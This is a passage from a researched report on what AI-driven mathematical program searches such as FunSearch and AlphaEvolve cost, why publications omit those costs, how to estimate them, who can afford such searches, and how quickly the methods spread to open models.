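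Some constructions now come from direct reasoning too. One of the August results is a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that mathematicians had not known to exist. An evolutionary search would have little to guide it here, because there is no obvious way to score how close a group is to being non-sofic. Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results, and Binder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-studied problems. It is therefore more useful to divide problems by whether a candidate can receive a meaningful partial score than by whether the answer is a construction or a proof.

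Proof search in Lean is most attractive when no expert is available to check a long argument. But its role may be changing, because a model can first find an argument in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. The two stages together cost about $1,050 by Binder's averages. That is more than DeepMind's price for a successful Lean search, but OpenAI's problems were generally much harder.

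The methods also overlap. The agent in *OEIS Open* has Python and algebra software alongside Lean, so it can compute examples before attempting a proof. A model with similar tools can write and run its own optimizer in response to one prompt. In Cognizant's 27-circle search, the first program was already good enough to set the record. None of these studies tested all three methods on the same problems with the same budget. For a numerical record, it makes sense to try a few direct prompts with code execution first, then pay for an evolutionary search if the best program falls short.

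## Why published work leaves the cost out

Most of the systems described so far have a reported cost, but none has a full account of what that cost covers. The table lists five things a reader would need to know, with a dash where the publications used in earlier sections give no figure.

| Work | Tokens | Dollars | Unsuccessful attempts | Evaluator computing | Human preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
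| FunSearch | – | For a reproduction | Yes | Yes | – |
| AlphaEvolve, white paper | – | – | By problem, not by run | – | – |
| AlphaEvolve, 67 problems | – | For one problem | By problem, not by run | – | Rough estimate |
| AlphaEvolve, game-playing | Yes, by type | Yes | Number of runs only | Machines, not hours | – |
| CodeEvolve | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| FrugalEvo | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| TTT-Discover | Average per attempt | Yes | By problem, not by run | Time limits only | – |
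| Sander's circle packings | – | Yes, by iteration | In part | Machine and time limits | – |
| DeepMind, Erdős problems | – | For solved problems | Number, not cost | – | – |
| OpenAI, ten problems | – | For solved problems | – | – | – |

Nine of the ten give some dollar amount, but the sample is biased because systems with known prices are easier to discuss. The other columns have far fewer entries. Only the game-playing paper gives total tokens split into input and output, and only the study of 67 problems estimates how long people spent preparing.

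### How common the omission is

In *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2026), Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published by the end of 2025. They recorded each study's models, datasets, results and evaluation metrics, but not its cost. They still conclude that the expense restricts the field to well-funded institutions, and say elsewhere that open-source versions significantly lower the barrier to entry. The two statements could be true of different systems, but readers can't tell which ones without prices.

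Four of the 32 studies are program-search papers from earlier sections, and at least two of those, on FunSearch and on AlphaEvolve's 67 problems, report part of the cost. Four papers are too few to estimate how often the field reports costs. The other 28 include a benchmark and a position paper, which have little or no search cost to report.

Papers on AI agents also seem to leave out cost, though the evidence is again thin. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked eight well-known papers that introduce tests for agents and found that none reported inference cost. They were slightly harsh on AgentBench, which gave the number of model calls but scored zero, although their rules allow half credit for a number of that kind. A single auditor did the scoring, and some of the papers predate most work on agents.

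Larger audits have checked whether papers report the GPUs they used. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues used a language model to search about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024. The model found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of them and the type in 24.2%. These shares are too low, because the model missed a lot. In a sample of 312 papers, it found the number in 116, while two researchers found it in 172. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, about 25% of the papers gave the number. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports a higher rate for 13,921 papers on language processing, of which 38.5% gave both the type and the number.

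Hao and colleagues asked authors how many GPUs they had used for those 312 papers, and the authors could give a number for 288. In more than a third of the sample, the authors had the figure but did not include it in the paper. GPU counts are only a rough guide to the cost of program search, though, because many of these searches use a model rented by the token and no GPUs of their own.

### Reasons with evidence behind them

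The best-documented reason is custom. Oved and colleagues note that researchers in this field measure runs by the number of proposals, which can hide large differences in token use. Researchers in neighboring areas have similar habits. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), on speeding up machine-learning code, gives each run 300 model queries to match an earlier budget set by METR, an AI evaluation group. The team says the query count is simple to track, but that people on a budget may care more about money.

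Another documented reason for omitting dollar costs is that prices change. Oved and colleagues therefore report tokens and leave readers to multiply by the current rate. Changing prices don't explain why a paper would also omit its token count.

Customers of a hosted model can't see the provider's hardware. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), a study of translating text into the programming language Dafny, gives this as the reason for reporting no GPU-hours. Instead, a short paragraph lists 3,494 requests, about 5.01 million prompt tokens, 0.43 million output tokens and a cost of about $5.

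Subscriptions make costs harder to see, because an extra model call adds nothing to a flat monthly fee, but the cost can still be estimated. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports about two months of work with AI agents under a subscription. The physicists recovered the token counts from their session transcripts and priced them at list rates. The total was comparable to the cost of the project's numerical checks on ordinary processors, which they put at roughly $6,000 to $20,000.

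Sometimes the software fails to save the figure. For *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of simulators written by language models, the providers returned token counts, and the program kept them while it ran but never copied them into the saved results. The team could therefore report the number of calls exactly, but not the number of tokens.

Some spending goes to work that is never published. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and, for 140 papers, compared the number of GPUs they reported using with the number in the paper. The authors reported more GPUs than the paper did in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Respondents said the extra GPUs could reflect experiments left out of the final paper. Nobody has run the same survey for token spending on program search, but abandoned trial runs would cause the same gap.

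### What conferences and journals ask for

Conference rules cover computing, but in terms that suit people who train models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, asks for the number of parameters, the total computing budget (for example, in GPU-hours) and the infrastructure. The budget can be an estimate, but it should cover all experiments, including those that did not lead to the published results. For its 2024 conference, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, asked for the amount of computing and the type of resources, such as GPUs, an internal cluster or a cloud provider. Neither list includes tokens or payments to a model provider.

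An older list, NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2021, was stricter in one respect because it asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs when a paper involved many experiments, as in a search for the best settings. Papers on program search could follow the same rule.

Enforcement is light. At ACL Rolling Review, authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection, although a paper that systematically skips the questions is rejected without review. Previously, only reviewers could see the answers. Under ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist now appears with each accepted paper, so readers can at least see when a team declined to answer.

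Hao and colleagues found that conferences with compulsory questions about computing tend to have higher reporting rates. The questions may explain this, but conferences also differ in subject and in who submits to them. Lack of space is a poor excuse for not reporting. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, limits papers to nine pages in 2026, but it doesn't count appendices or the checklist, and it rejects papers that omit the checklist.

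Researchers never have to answer these questions for most work on mathematical discovery. Of the 32 studies that Jansari and colleagues reviewed, 21 were preprints, four appeared in Nature-family journals and only five at machine-learning conferences. For journals, the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes work on a common rule for declaring the use of AI. The rule is meant to have authors describe their methods openly and acknowledge work that isn't their own, and the Council says that agreeing on a rule for articles alone is already a significant challenge.

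### Reasons that remain guesses

Confidentiality is the obvious explanation when a company withholds a cost, but it is an inference. The AlphaEvolve white paper omits the "compute budget" without giving a reason, which is consistent with secrecy. Both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have disclosed some costs. DeepMind published an estimate for FunSearch, and OpenAI gave the token cost of its ten solutions but withheld the number of problems it had tried.

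Another reason, again inferred, is that a laboratory running its own unreleased model has no market price to quote. Both companies got round this by using a substitute price, which is useful as long as readers know it is a substitute. FunSearch's developers priced a run with the public model StarCoder instead of their own Codey, and OpenAI used the token rates of a model already on sale.

Teams may also leave out a cost because it would make the result look expensive. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest this about agent benchmarks, though they say they are speculating. It is easier to find researchers who advertise low costs. Sander put "$28" in the title of the circle-packing paper, and FrugalEvo's main selling point is its low price. If low costs are more likely to be reported than high ones, published costs understate what a typical result costs. The size of this bias is unknown because measuring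 it would require the unpublished costs.

### The case for leaving out the dollars

A dollar figure dates quickly. FunSearch's estimate is three years old, and a newer model would do similar work for much less.

A dollar figure can also mislead on the day it appears, because providers discount stored prompts and the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts. At the May 2026 prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 given in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a 300,000-token prompt cost $1.50 if it was new and 15 cents if the provider had already stored it.

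These are good reasons not to publish a dollar figure alone, but they don't justify leaving out token counts, which anyone can reprice later. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on video editing and similar work, makes a sensible compromise by calculating a cost of about $7,477 from logs and published prices rather than the providers' invoices. The result may differ from what the developers paid, but another team can repeat the calculation or update the prices.

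### How FunSearch's price got lost

A table in Sander's paper compares the new system with AlphaEvolve and FunSearch and lists the cost of both older systems as "Not disclosed". This is wrong for FunSearch, whose cost was disclosed. The AlphaEvolve white paper gives no cost, but Georgiev and colleagues later published a figure for one problem.

The mistake is easy to make because Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the price in one sentence on the seventh page of the supplement, which is a separate file. The sentence is in a section called "Distributed setup and energy usage", and neither that heading nor the supplement's table of contents mentions cost. Sander cites the main article. Sander's reference list also names the wrong first author for AlphaEvolve, which suggests that nobody checked this part of the paper closely against the originals.

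The error supports Sander's larger claim that FunSearch needs infrastructure available only to large research laboratories, but the FunSearch supplement describes a set-up of 15 rented GPUs and five servers for two days. Anyone who copies the table will repeat the mistake. A price is safest in the abstract or the main results table, next to a note on what it covers.

### Estimating a missing cost

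Readers can often put limits on a missing cost. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* does this for its own lost token counts. It estimates a total of roughly 1 million to 10 million tokens, based on 1,959 calls with an expected 1,000 to 2,000 prompt tokens each. At 2026 prices, that comes to between a few dollars and the low tens of dollars. The paper notes that a billing record would settle the exact figure.

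For program search, the same approach gives

Low estimate = calls × (fewest input tokens × lowest input price + fewest output tokens × lowest output price)

and the high estimate uses the largest plausible values. CodeEvolve's circle-packing search is a useful test because its cost is known. It made about 400 calls to a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose the paper had given only that information. The token counts that Oved and colleagues measured suggest a range for the length of a call, and *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives both models' prices for November 2025.

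| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400 | 400 |
| Input tokens per call | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Input and output price per million | $0.30 and $2.50 (all Flash) | $1.25 and $10 (all Pro) |
| Cost per call | $0.008 | $0.1375 |
| Total | $3.20 | $55 |

The actual cost was about $35, within the estimated range of $3.20 to $55. The high estimate is 17 times the low one. Because the uncertain quantities multiply each other, the best single guess is the geometric mean, √(3.20 × 55), or about $13, give or take a factor of four. The actual cost was 2.6 times that guess.

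A few more facts would narrow the range. If the paper reported that every call went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low estimate would rise to $13. If it also gave an average reply length of 6,000 tokens, the range would shrink to $29 to $39, even with the input length unknown. The number of output tokens is the most useful missing figure because each output token costs eight times as much as an input token.

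Some papers report the number of proposals instead of the number of model calls. If the estimate assumes a token count per call, the total must then be multiplied by about 1.3 to 1.8 to cover retries and extra calls. Discounts for stored prompts or slower processing lower the cost. The estimate also covers only one run. If the team made 20 runs and published the best, the true cost could be 20 times as high, and readers couldn't tell from the published run.

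### A minimal reporting standard

A reader could recalculate the cost of almost any program search from five pieces of information. The example gives them for four runs of the invented Sonnet 5.5 search from the first section, with made-up details where that section gave none.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Tokens by type | 40 million new input, none reread from storage, 10 million output, of which 6 million were reasoning |
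| Model and date | Claude Sonnet 5.5 at batch prices ($1 and $5 per million), December 1–4, 2026 |
| Evaluator hours | 533 core-hours, including programs that crashed or timed out |
| All runs attempted | Four full runs, one of which succeeded, and no earlier trials |
| Human hours | Three hours of preparation and one hour checking the result |

This success cost about $111 ($90 for tokens and about $21 for the evaluator) and took four hours of someone's time. A reader in 2028 could update the figure by changing only the prices.

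The date matters because providers sometimes give an existing model name to a new version without announcing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for describing an agent run therefore includes the date, along with input and output tokens, tool calls, running time, dollar cost and the source of the prices. For program search, the template would also need reasoning and stored tokens, evaluator hours, abandoned runs and human time.

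Most of the cost takes little work to record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two existing agent programs to make them save such a record after every run. Oved and colleagues point out that the logs of evolutionary searches already contain the tokens. Human time is the exception, because software doesn't record it and people rarely do. A rough estimate would still help, such as the "few hours" per problem that Georgiev and colleagues give for AlphaEvolve.

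Companies that keep their costs confidential could also meet most of this standard. They could count the tokens, price them at a named public model's rates, and say how many problems and runs they tried.

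## Who can run these searches

Sander concluded from ten circle-packing records, found for $27.72, that this kind of discovery is open to "anyone with an API key and a laptop". (An API key is the credential that lets a program use a paid model.) That is roughly true of running a search, since the code is free, some runs cost a dollar or two, and a PC can evaluate circle packings overnight. Finding something new also takes a suitable problem, knowledge of the best existing result, a sound evaluator and sometimes much more computing power than a laptop has. The outsiders who have set records usually had several of these already.

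### What a newcomer needs besides money

A program must be able to score answers to the problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve searches in which the evaluator returned diagnostics, such as counters and plots, along with the score. Designing the score took mathematical judgment. In one set of experiments, the team required candidates to have one property and ranked those that did by other measures.

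The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in a passage that Willison quoted in September 2026, that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Tao wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would be hard on newcomers who rely on public lists of problems.

A newcomer also has to know what others have already done. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, thought they had used AI to solve an open Erdős problem. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

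*Optimization Constants in Mathematics* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) is a good starting point for numerical records. This online table lists the best known bounds on dozens of constants and links to 12 related sites. Such tables can be out of date. One 2026 version listed 2.2202 as the best lower bound on the cap set capacity, although X-evolve had reached 2.2203 the year before.

Sometimes a record is made public without the method that produced it. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve searches for bounds on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(4,13), for example, is the smallest group size that guarantees either four people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Many earlier bounds come from personal communications with no published algorithm, so the team compared its results only with bounds that had a public reference and came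 from a computer search.

Setting up a search also takes time, up to a few hours per problem by Georgiev and colleagues' estimate. They were four specialists, including Tao, working with Google's own system, and they got better at writing prompts with practice. They also found that AlphaEvolve exploits the advice it is given as fully as it can while keeping to its gist, so bad advice could waste a run. A newcomer's first problem will probably take longer than a few hours.

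### FunSearch for working mathematicians

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) released a version of FunSearch for mathematicians with no training in machine learning and no access to a computing cluster. The user edits a short Python file and chooses a model, either directly from a provider or through OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. The software checks each generated program for dangerous operations, such as system commands, before running it.

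The team tested seven models on three problems. The first was the eight-dimensional cap set problem. The second was to choose as many whole numbers as possible between 0 and 5,000 so that, for every prime, the chosen numbers miss at least one remainder when divided by that prime. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 break this rule because they leave all three possible remainders when divided by 3. Mathematicians use lists that follow the rule to prove that primes keep occurring close together. The third problem was to place points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle.

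Each model had eight runs per problem, with the same budget of two million price-weighted tokens per run. The table gives the best of the eight:

| Model | Cost per run | Cap set | Numbers kept | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known result | – | 512 | 672 | 110 |
| Codestral Mamba | $0.50 | 448 | 560 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 379 | 582 | 90 |
| Mistral Tiny | $0.80 | 448 | 575 | 90 |
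| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.88 | 392 | 561 | 88 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $3 | 394 | 561 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $8 | 396 | 564 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | $20 | 397 | 563 | 96 |

None of these 168 runs matched a known record. They and six longer runs at $25 each cost about $960 in model charges. The best cap set had 448 points, the same size a person gets by multiplying the 112-point set in six dimensions by the four-point set in two.

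The tests were meant to compare models rather than to break records, and the models date from early 2025. The team deliberately chose a hard version of the whole-number problem, in which the seed program keeps at most two numbers. Current models would probably do better. Still, the results suggest that someone spending their first few dollars on these searches is more likely to gain practice than to make a discovery.

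More expensive models did not always give better results. GPT-4o cost 40 times as much as Codestral Mamba but found a smaller cap set. Longer runs didn't help much either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total beat the $25 runs on two of the three problems. Ellenberg and colleagues report an advantage on all three, but their tables show a tie on the grid problem.

The set-up made a bigger difference. When the team required the grid points to form a symmetric pattern, Mistral Tiny's best set on the 64 × 64 grid grew from 86 points to 96, as many as GPT-4o had found without that requirement. Across nine grid sizes, the symmetric version matched the largest known set five times and the basic version once. The team also tried starting with a full grid and removing points, which is mathematically equivalent to adding them, but the evolved programs then did worse on average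 than removing points at random. A mathematician has to come up with such variations, but can try them by changing a few lines of code.

The developers were already experienced. Ellenberg co-authored the original FunSearch paper, and Andrew Sutherland, another member of the team, maintains the database of records for the whole-number problem. The team had free credits from the model developer Mistral and ran some computations on a Harvard cluster.

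### Records from outside the large laboratories

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Program Synthesis for Quasi-Monte Carlo Design* (Sadikov, 2026) comes closer to the case of one person with a modest budget. Amir Sadikov, of the University of California, San Francisco, used OpenEvolve to spread points evenly over a square, which makes some numerical calculations more accurate.

The star discrepancy measures how evenly the points are spread over the square. It is the largest difference between a rectangle's area and the fraction of the points inside it, over all rectangles whose lower-left corner is the square's lower-left corner. With one point, the best position is (0.618, 0.618). A full-height rectangle that stops just short of the point has an area of almost 0.618 and contains no points. The smallest rectangle that includes the point has an area of 0.382 and contains all of them. Both differences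 are 0.618, and moving the point would increase the largest difference.

Sadikov's search matched the best possible arrangements for up to ten points and beat the best published ones at every tested size of 40 points or more. For 100 points, it lowered the discrepancy from 0.0188 to 0.0150.

The search depended on several of Sadikov's choices. The evaluator computed the discrepancy exactly, and the seed program used a known lattice. Sadikov also split the search into two stages, asking first for direct formulas and then for programs that refine a layout with an optimizer. For 16 points, the first stage lowered the discrepancy only from 0.0962 to 0.0924, and the second lowered it to 0.0744.

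Some of the records didn't need a language model. Starting from a simple lattice of 100 points, the standard optimizer SLSQP reached 0.0153 by itself, achieving more than 90% of the improvement on the old record. But for 40 points, SLSQP alone fell short of the old record, and the evolved program narrowly beat that record. Sadikov deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which shows how much the evolved programs added.

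The paper gives no price, but a run made about 2,000 model calls of roughly 4,000 tokens each. The run would cost about $2 at the rate Ellenberg and colleagues paid for the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A second project searched for better settings for Sobol' sequences, a standard way of generating evenly spread points. Evaluation was the larger expense. Testing one candidate took about 8.2 million sample points, and the whole search took 96 hours on a workstation. Renting 64 processor cores for that long at $0.04 per core-hour would cost about $246. The search started from settings that researchers had published in 2008 and changed them in only three of 32 dimensions. Searches that started from random settings mostly gave worse results than the 2008 settings.

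Other outsiders have used EinsteinArena, the website where AI agents compete on open problems. These agents don't necessarily use evolutionary program search, but most of the problems come from AlphaEvolve's list. One participant, Justin Kang, worked on the second autocorrelation inequality, on which AlphaEvolve had reached 0.961. According to *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (Kang, 2026), agents ran experiments around the clock, but Kang came up with the idea that got them past a plateau.

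The score in this problem is a ratio, A(f) ÷ B(f), computed from a function f. Kang had the agents maximize a difference instead:

A(f) − λ × B(f)

where λ is the best ratio so far. B(f) is positive, so any function that makes the difference positive has a ratio above λ. The new ratio then becomes λ, and the process repeats. The technique, Dinkelbach's method, dates from 1967. Together with other standard techniques, it brought the score to 0.96272 within about a week. Kang's jobs ran on GPUs managed by Slurm, software that schedules work on computing clusters, so this was not a laptop project. Kang gives no cost.

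Bianchi and colleagues, who run EinsteinArena, present its results as the work of autonomous agents and say that Dinkelbach's method emerged on the platform. Kang's account shows that people can contribute important ideas unseen. The website doesn't collect information about who operates an agent, so its records don't show how many participants are amateurs or how much help their agents had.

The website's best-known result is a new lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593 spheres. An agent built by Woosang Lim found a much better arrangement of 594 spheres, although some still overlapped slightly. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, shrank the overlaps almost to nothing by replacing the score with one that was easier to optimize. It then found that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them removed the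 overlaps completely. After these independent participants had reached 594 and contributed the key technique, the website's organizers, Bianchi and colleagues, had agents extend the result to 604.

Bianchi and colleagues count 11 new records, but these vary greatly in importance. The improvement for packing 21 circles in a rectangle was about five millionths of a percent. The largest improvement, 8%, was on a problem related to the prime number theorem, but the paper notes that substantially better solutions were already known.

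Amateurs have had more striking success with proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that most of the new AI results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. That was before OpenAI's announcement of May 20, 2026. Price, for instance, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve a 60-year-old problem, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs and relies on others to do so. In program search, the evaluator does much of that checking, which makes the method safer for someone without training, provided the evaluator is correct.

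### What different budgets buy

The table shows how many runs three round budgets would buy at the prices reported so far. Only the FunSearch price includes the evaluator.

| Search | Price per run | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellenberg and colleagues' FunSearch, cheapest models | $0.50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| FrugalEvo, GPT models | $2 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Sander's circle packings | $27.72 | 1 | 18 | 180 |
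| TTT-Discover | $500 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Original FunSearch, priced reproduction | $800 to $1,400 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| AlphaEvolve, game-playing | $5,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sander's actual limit was $30, which is within reach of many hobbyists in rich countries. But a single run may fail. If one run in ten succeeds, it takes 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Those runs would cost $58 at $2 each, about $800 at Sander's price and $14,500 at TTT-Discover's. Someone with $500 is usually better off with a cheap search they can repeat than with one expensive attempt.

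The same dollar price is harder to afford where incomes are low. For a mathematician who earns a tenth as much as a colleague abroad, a $28 run takes the same share of income as a $280 run does for the colleague. Free credits could remove this disadvantage, but the known recipients in these cases were already well placed. Mistral gave credits to a team with members at MIT and Oxford, and the TTT-Discover team, partly based at Stanford, had credits from two companies.

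Commercial models also require an account, an accepted means of payment and a provider that serves the user's country. Open-weight models avoid many of these obstacles because anyone with a suitable machine can run them. They can be cheap too, as in CodeEvolve's $6 search with Qwen3-Coder-30B. But a laptop can't run the larger ones at a useful speed, so many users would still have to rent GPUs or pay a company that hosts the model.

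The computing power that a slow evaluator needs is harder to reduce. The example command for TTT-Discover uses 400 processors, and switching to a cheaper model would not reduce that number. Newcomers with little computing power are better off choosing problems that a program can score in seconds or minutes.

### Who checks the results

Cheap searches produce more submissions, which a small number of people have to review. Three mathematicians maintain *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*. According to the notice on its front page, *A curated collection of optimization constants*, they review submissions for plausibility and replicability but don't certify that the bounds are correct, so readers have to judge whether a bound is safe to use.

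EinsteinArena automates more of the work. An agent must solve a small computational puzzle to register, which takes little computation for one account but a lot for thousands. The evaluators are public, so agents can test their solutions before submitting them. To take first place, a solution has to beat the leader by a minimum amount, which Bianchi and colleagues set separately for each problem. This keeps rounding differences from counting as records.

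People still have to maintain the evaluators. Bianchi and colleagues often had to strengthen theirs against invalid solutions and numerical errors. On the kissing number problem, the overlaps became too small to measure with ordinary computer precision, so the team had to use 80-digit arithmetic.

Databases that depend on human editors are more restrictive. By 2024, OEIS, the encyclopedia of integer sequences, had banned submissions written largely by language models and sequences generated in bulk by any automatic process. Its editors are volunteers who are "often overwhelmed", according to OEIS's *Why am I limited to 3 submissions*. In an August 2026 mailing-list exchange, *Understanding of Terminology* (Neel, 2026), Sean Irvine explained on the editors' behalf that an "arbitrary computation" is a sequence that clearly came from a computer and either has no mathematics attached or depends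 on arbitrary rules. A newcomer who submits a number without explaining why it matters is likely to be turned away.

Long proofs take more work to check than numerical records. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote the text, "but no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Ars Technica (2026) reported in May that the preprint server arXiv would ban people for a year for submitting inappropriate AI-generated content.

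Journals offer more thorough review but are slow. The Journal of Integer Sequences took a median of 197 days to reach a decision for its 2025 volume. Other contributors beat eight of Sander's ten circle-packing records within a month, so a paper reporting such a record could be out of date long before a journal accepted it. A public database with an automatic checker suits these results better, and journal review makes more sense for a new method or a construction that explains something.

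## How fast the ability spreads

An open-source copy of AlphaEvolve was available within a week of its announcement, and it matched one of AlphaEvolve's best-known results within three weeks. Searches with open-weight models took six to eight months to set new records. Cheap searches have spread quickly since then, but the largest mathematical results of 2026 came from models that only their developers could use.

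### From the announcement to outside records

Copying a search system is easier than reproducing its results, and finding new results is harder still. After AlphaEvolve was announced, these steps happened in roughly that order.

| Date | Event | Time since announcement | What had spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Google DeepMind announces AlphaEvolve | – | – |
| May 15, 2025 | Sharma creates the OpenEvolve repository | 1 day | The start of a copy |
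| May 20, 2025 | OpenEvolve's public release | 6 days | A working copy |
| By June 4, 2025 | OpenEvolve finds AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles | 21 days | A reproduced result |
| September 2025 | ShinkaEvolve beats that packing with commercial models | about 4 months | A slightly better result |
| November 28, 2025 | ThetaEvolve sets two records with a small open-weight model | 198 days | Slightly better results |
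| December 9, 2025 | Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve in private preview | 209 days | Commercial access for some |
| January 2026 | TTT-Discover sets records with an open-weight model | about 8 months | New results from scratch |
| July 9, 2026 | Google releases AlphaEvolve to all cloud customers | 421 days | Commercial access for all |
| September 2, 2026 | Sander submits ten circle-packing records | 476 days | One person's records |

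OpenEvolve's first public result, a score of 2.634 on the circle problem, only equaled the human record. Sharma presented it as matching AlphaEvolve to within 0.04%, but AlphaEvolve had beaten that record by just 0.07%. Sharma also helped the search get past a plateau by changing the settings and rewriting the prompt to suggest optimization techniques. The program then began using the solver SLSQP.

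The full reproduction followed within about two weeks. Sharma, posting as codelion (2025) in *Show HN*, said it took about 800 iterations and 3 million tokens, and that the tokens also covered several other experiments. Even at $10 per million, the current output price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tokens would cost $30.

Which result counts as the first new record set with an open-weight model depends on how large an improvement has to be. Wang and colleagues describe ThetaEvolve as the first system of its kind to set records with a small open model. Its circle packing beat ShinkaEvolve's by 0.00000025, and its other record came from adjusting AlphaEvolve's published solution. TTT-Discover's January result is a more convincing first discovery because TTT-Discover started from random solutions and improved the minimum overlap bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

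Google's commercial service played little part in this early spread, because free copies had been available for more than a year when Beyer announced its general release. Sander's records depended on finding a neglected table of packings, so they are not evidence of a 16-month technical delay. Sadikov, also working alone, set records the same way with evenly spread point sets.

All these delays would be longer if measured from when Google first had the ability. At the announcement, Novikov and colleagues said that Google's data centers had already been using a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve for over a year. Outsiders copied the system six days after learning about it, so secrecy delayed them far more than engineering did.

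### Published methods and falling prices

Others copied AlphaEvolve quickly because Google had published the method. FunSearch's developers had described the basic loop in 2023, and the AlphaEvolve white paper explained what had changed. OpenEvolve matched AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result even though, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Barbarians at the Gate*, it lacked AlphaEvolve's feature for evolving its own prompts.

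The method then became cheaper to try as AI prices fell. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. On mathematics, it fell 16- to 19-fold per year.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 66% per quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. If the same holds for program search, waiting a few months saves the most money on tasks that the best models have only just learned to do.

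The cost of a whole run falls more slowly than the price of its tokens. In the invented Sonnet 5.5 run from the first section, the tokens cost $22.50 and the evaluator $5.33. If token prices fell 13-fold, the tokens would cost $1.73, but the run would still cost $7.06, about a quarter of the original total. The three hours of preparation would cost as much as before.

Circle packing is a rough check on the trend. In 2025, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score for $35 with Gemini models. In 2026, FrugalEvo's best run beat it for $1.68 with GPT models, about 21 times less. But CodeEvolve also beat the score for $6 with an open model, and from that figure the cost fell less than fourfold. Better search methods explain part of the drop in both comparisons, so neither measures token prices alone.

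Some of the decline may also be temporary. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so customers may be paying less than the true cost. This is less of a risk for models that people run on their own hardware.

### The gap between open and closed models

Anyone who wants to download a model has to wait for an open-weight release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the wait as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

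These figures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer.

Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

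Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which may explain why open models look better on them. An unsolved problem is more like a private test because nobody can train on its answer. The longer estimate is therefore probably better for predicting how soon an open model can make a new discovery, and the shorter one for predicting how soon it can reproduce a published result.

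For many program searches, a model well behind the frontier is good enough. ThetaEvolve used one with only 8 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A hobbyist with such a card can run the model without paying for tokens, though more slowly than a data center would.

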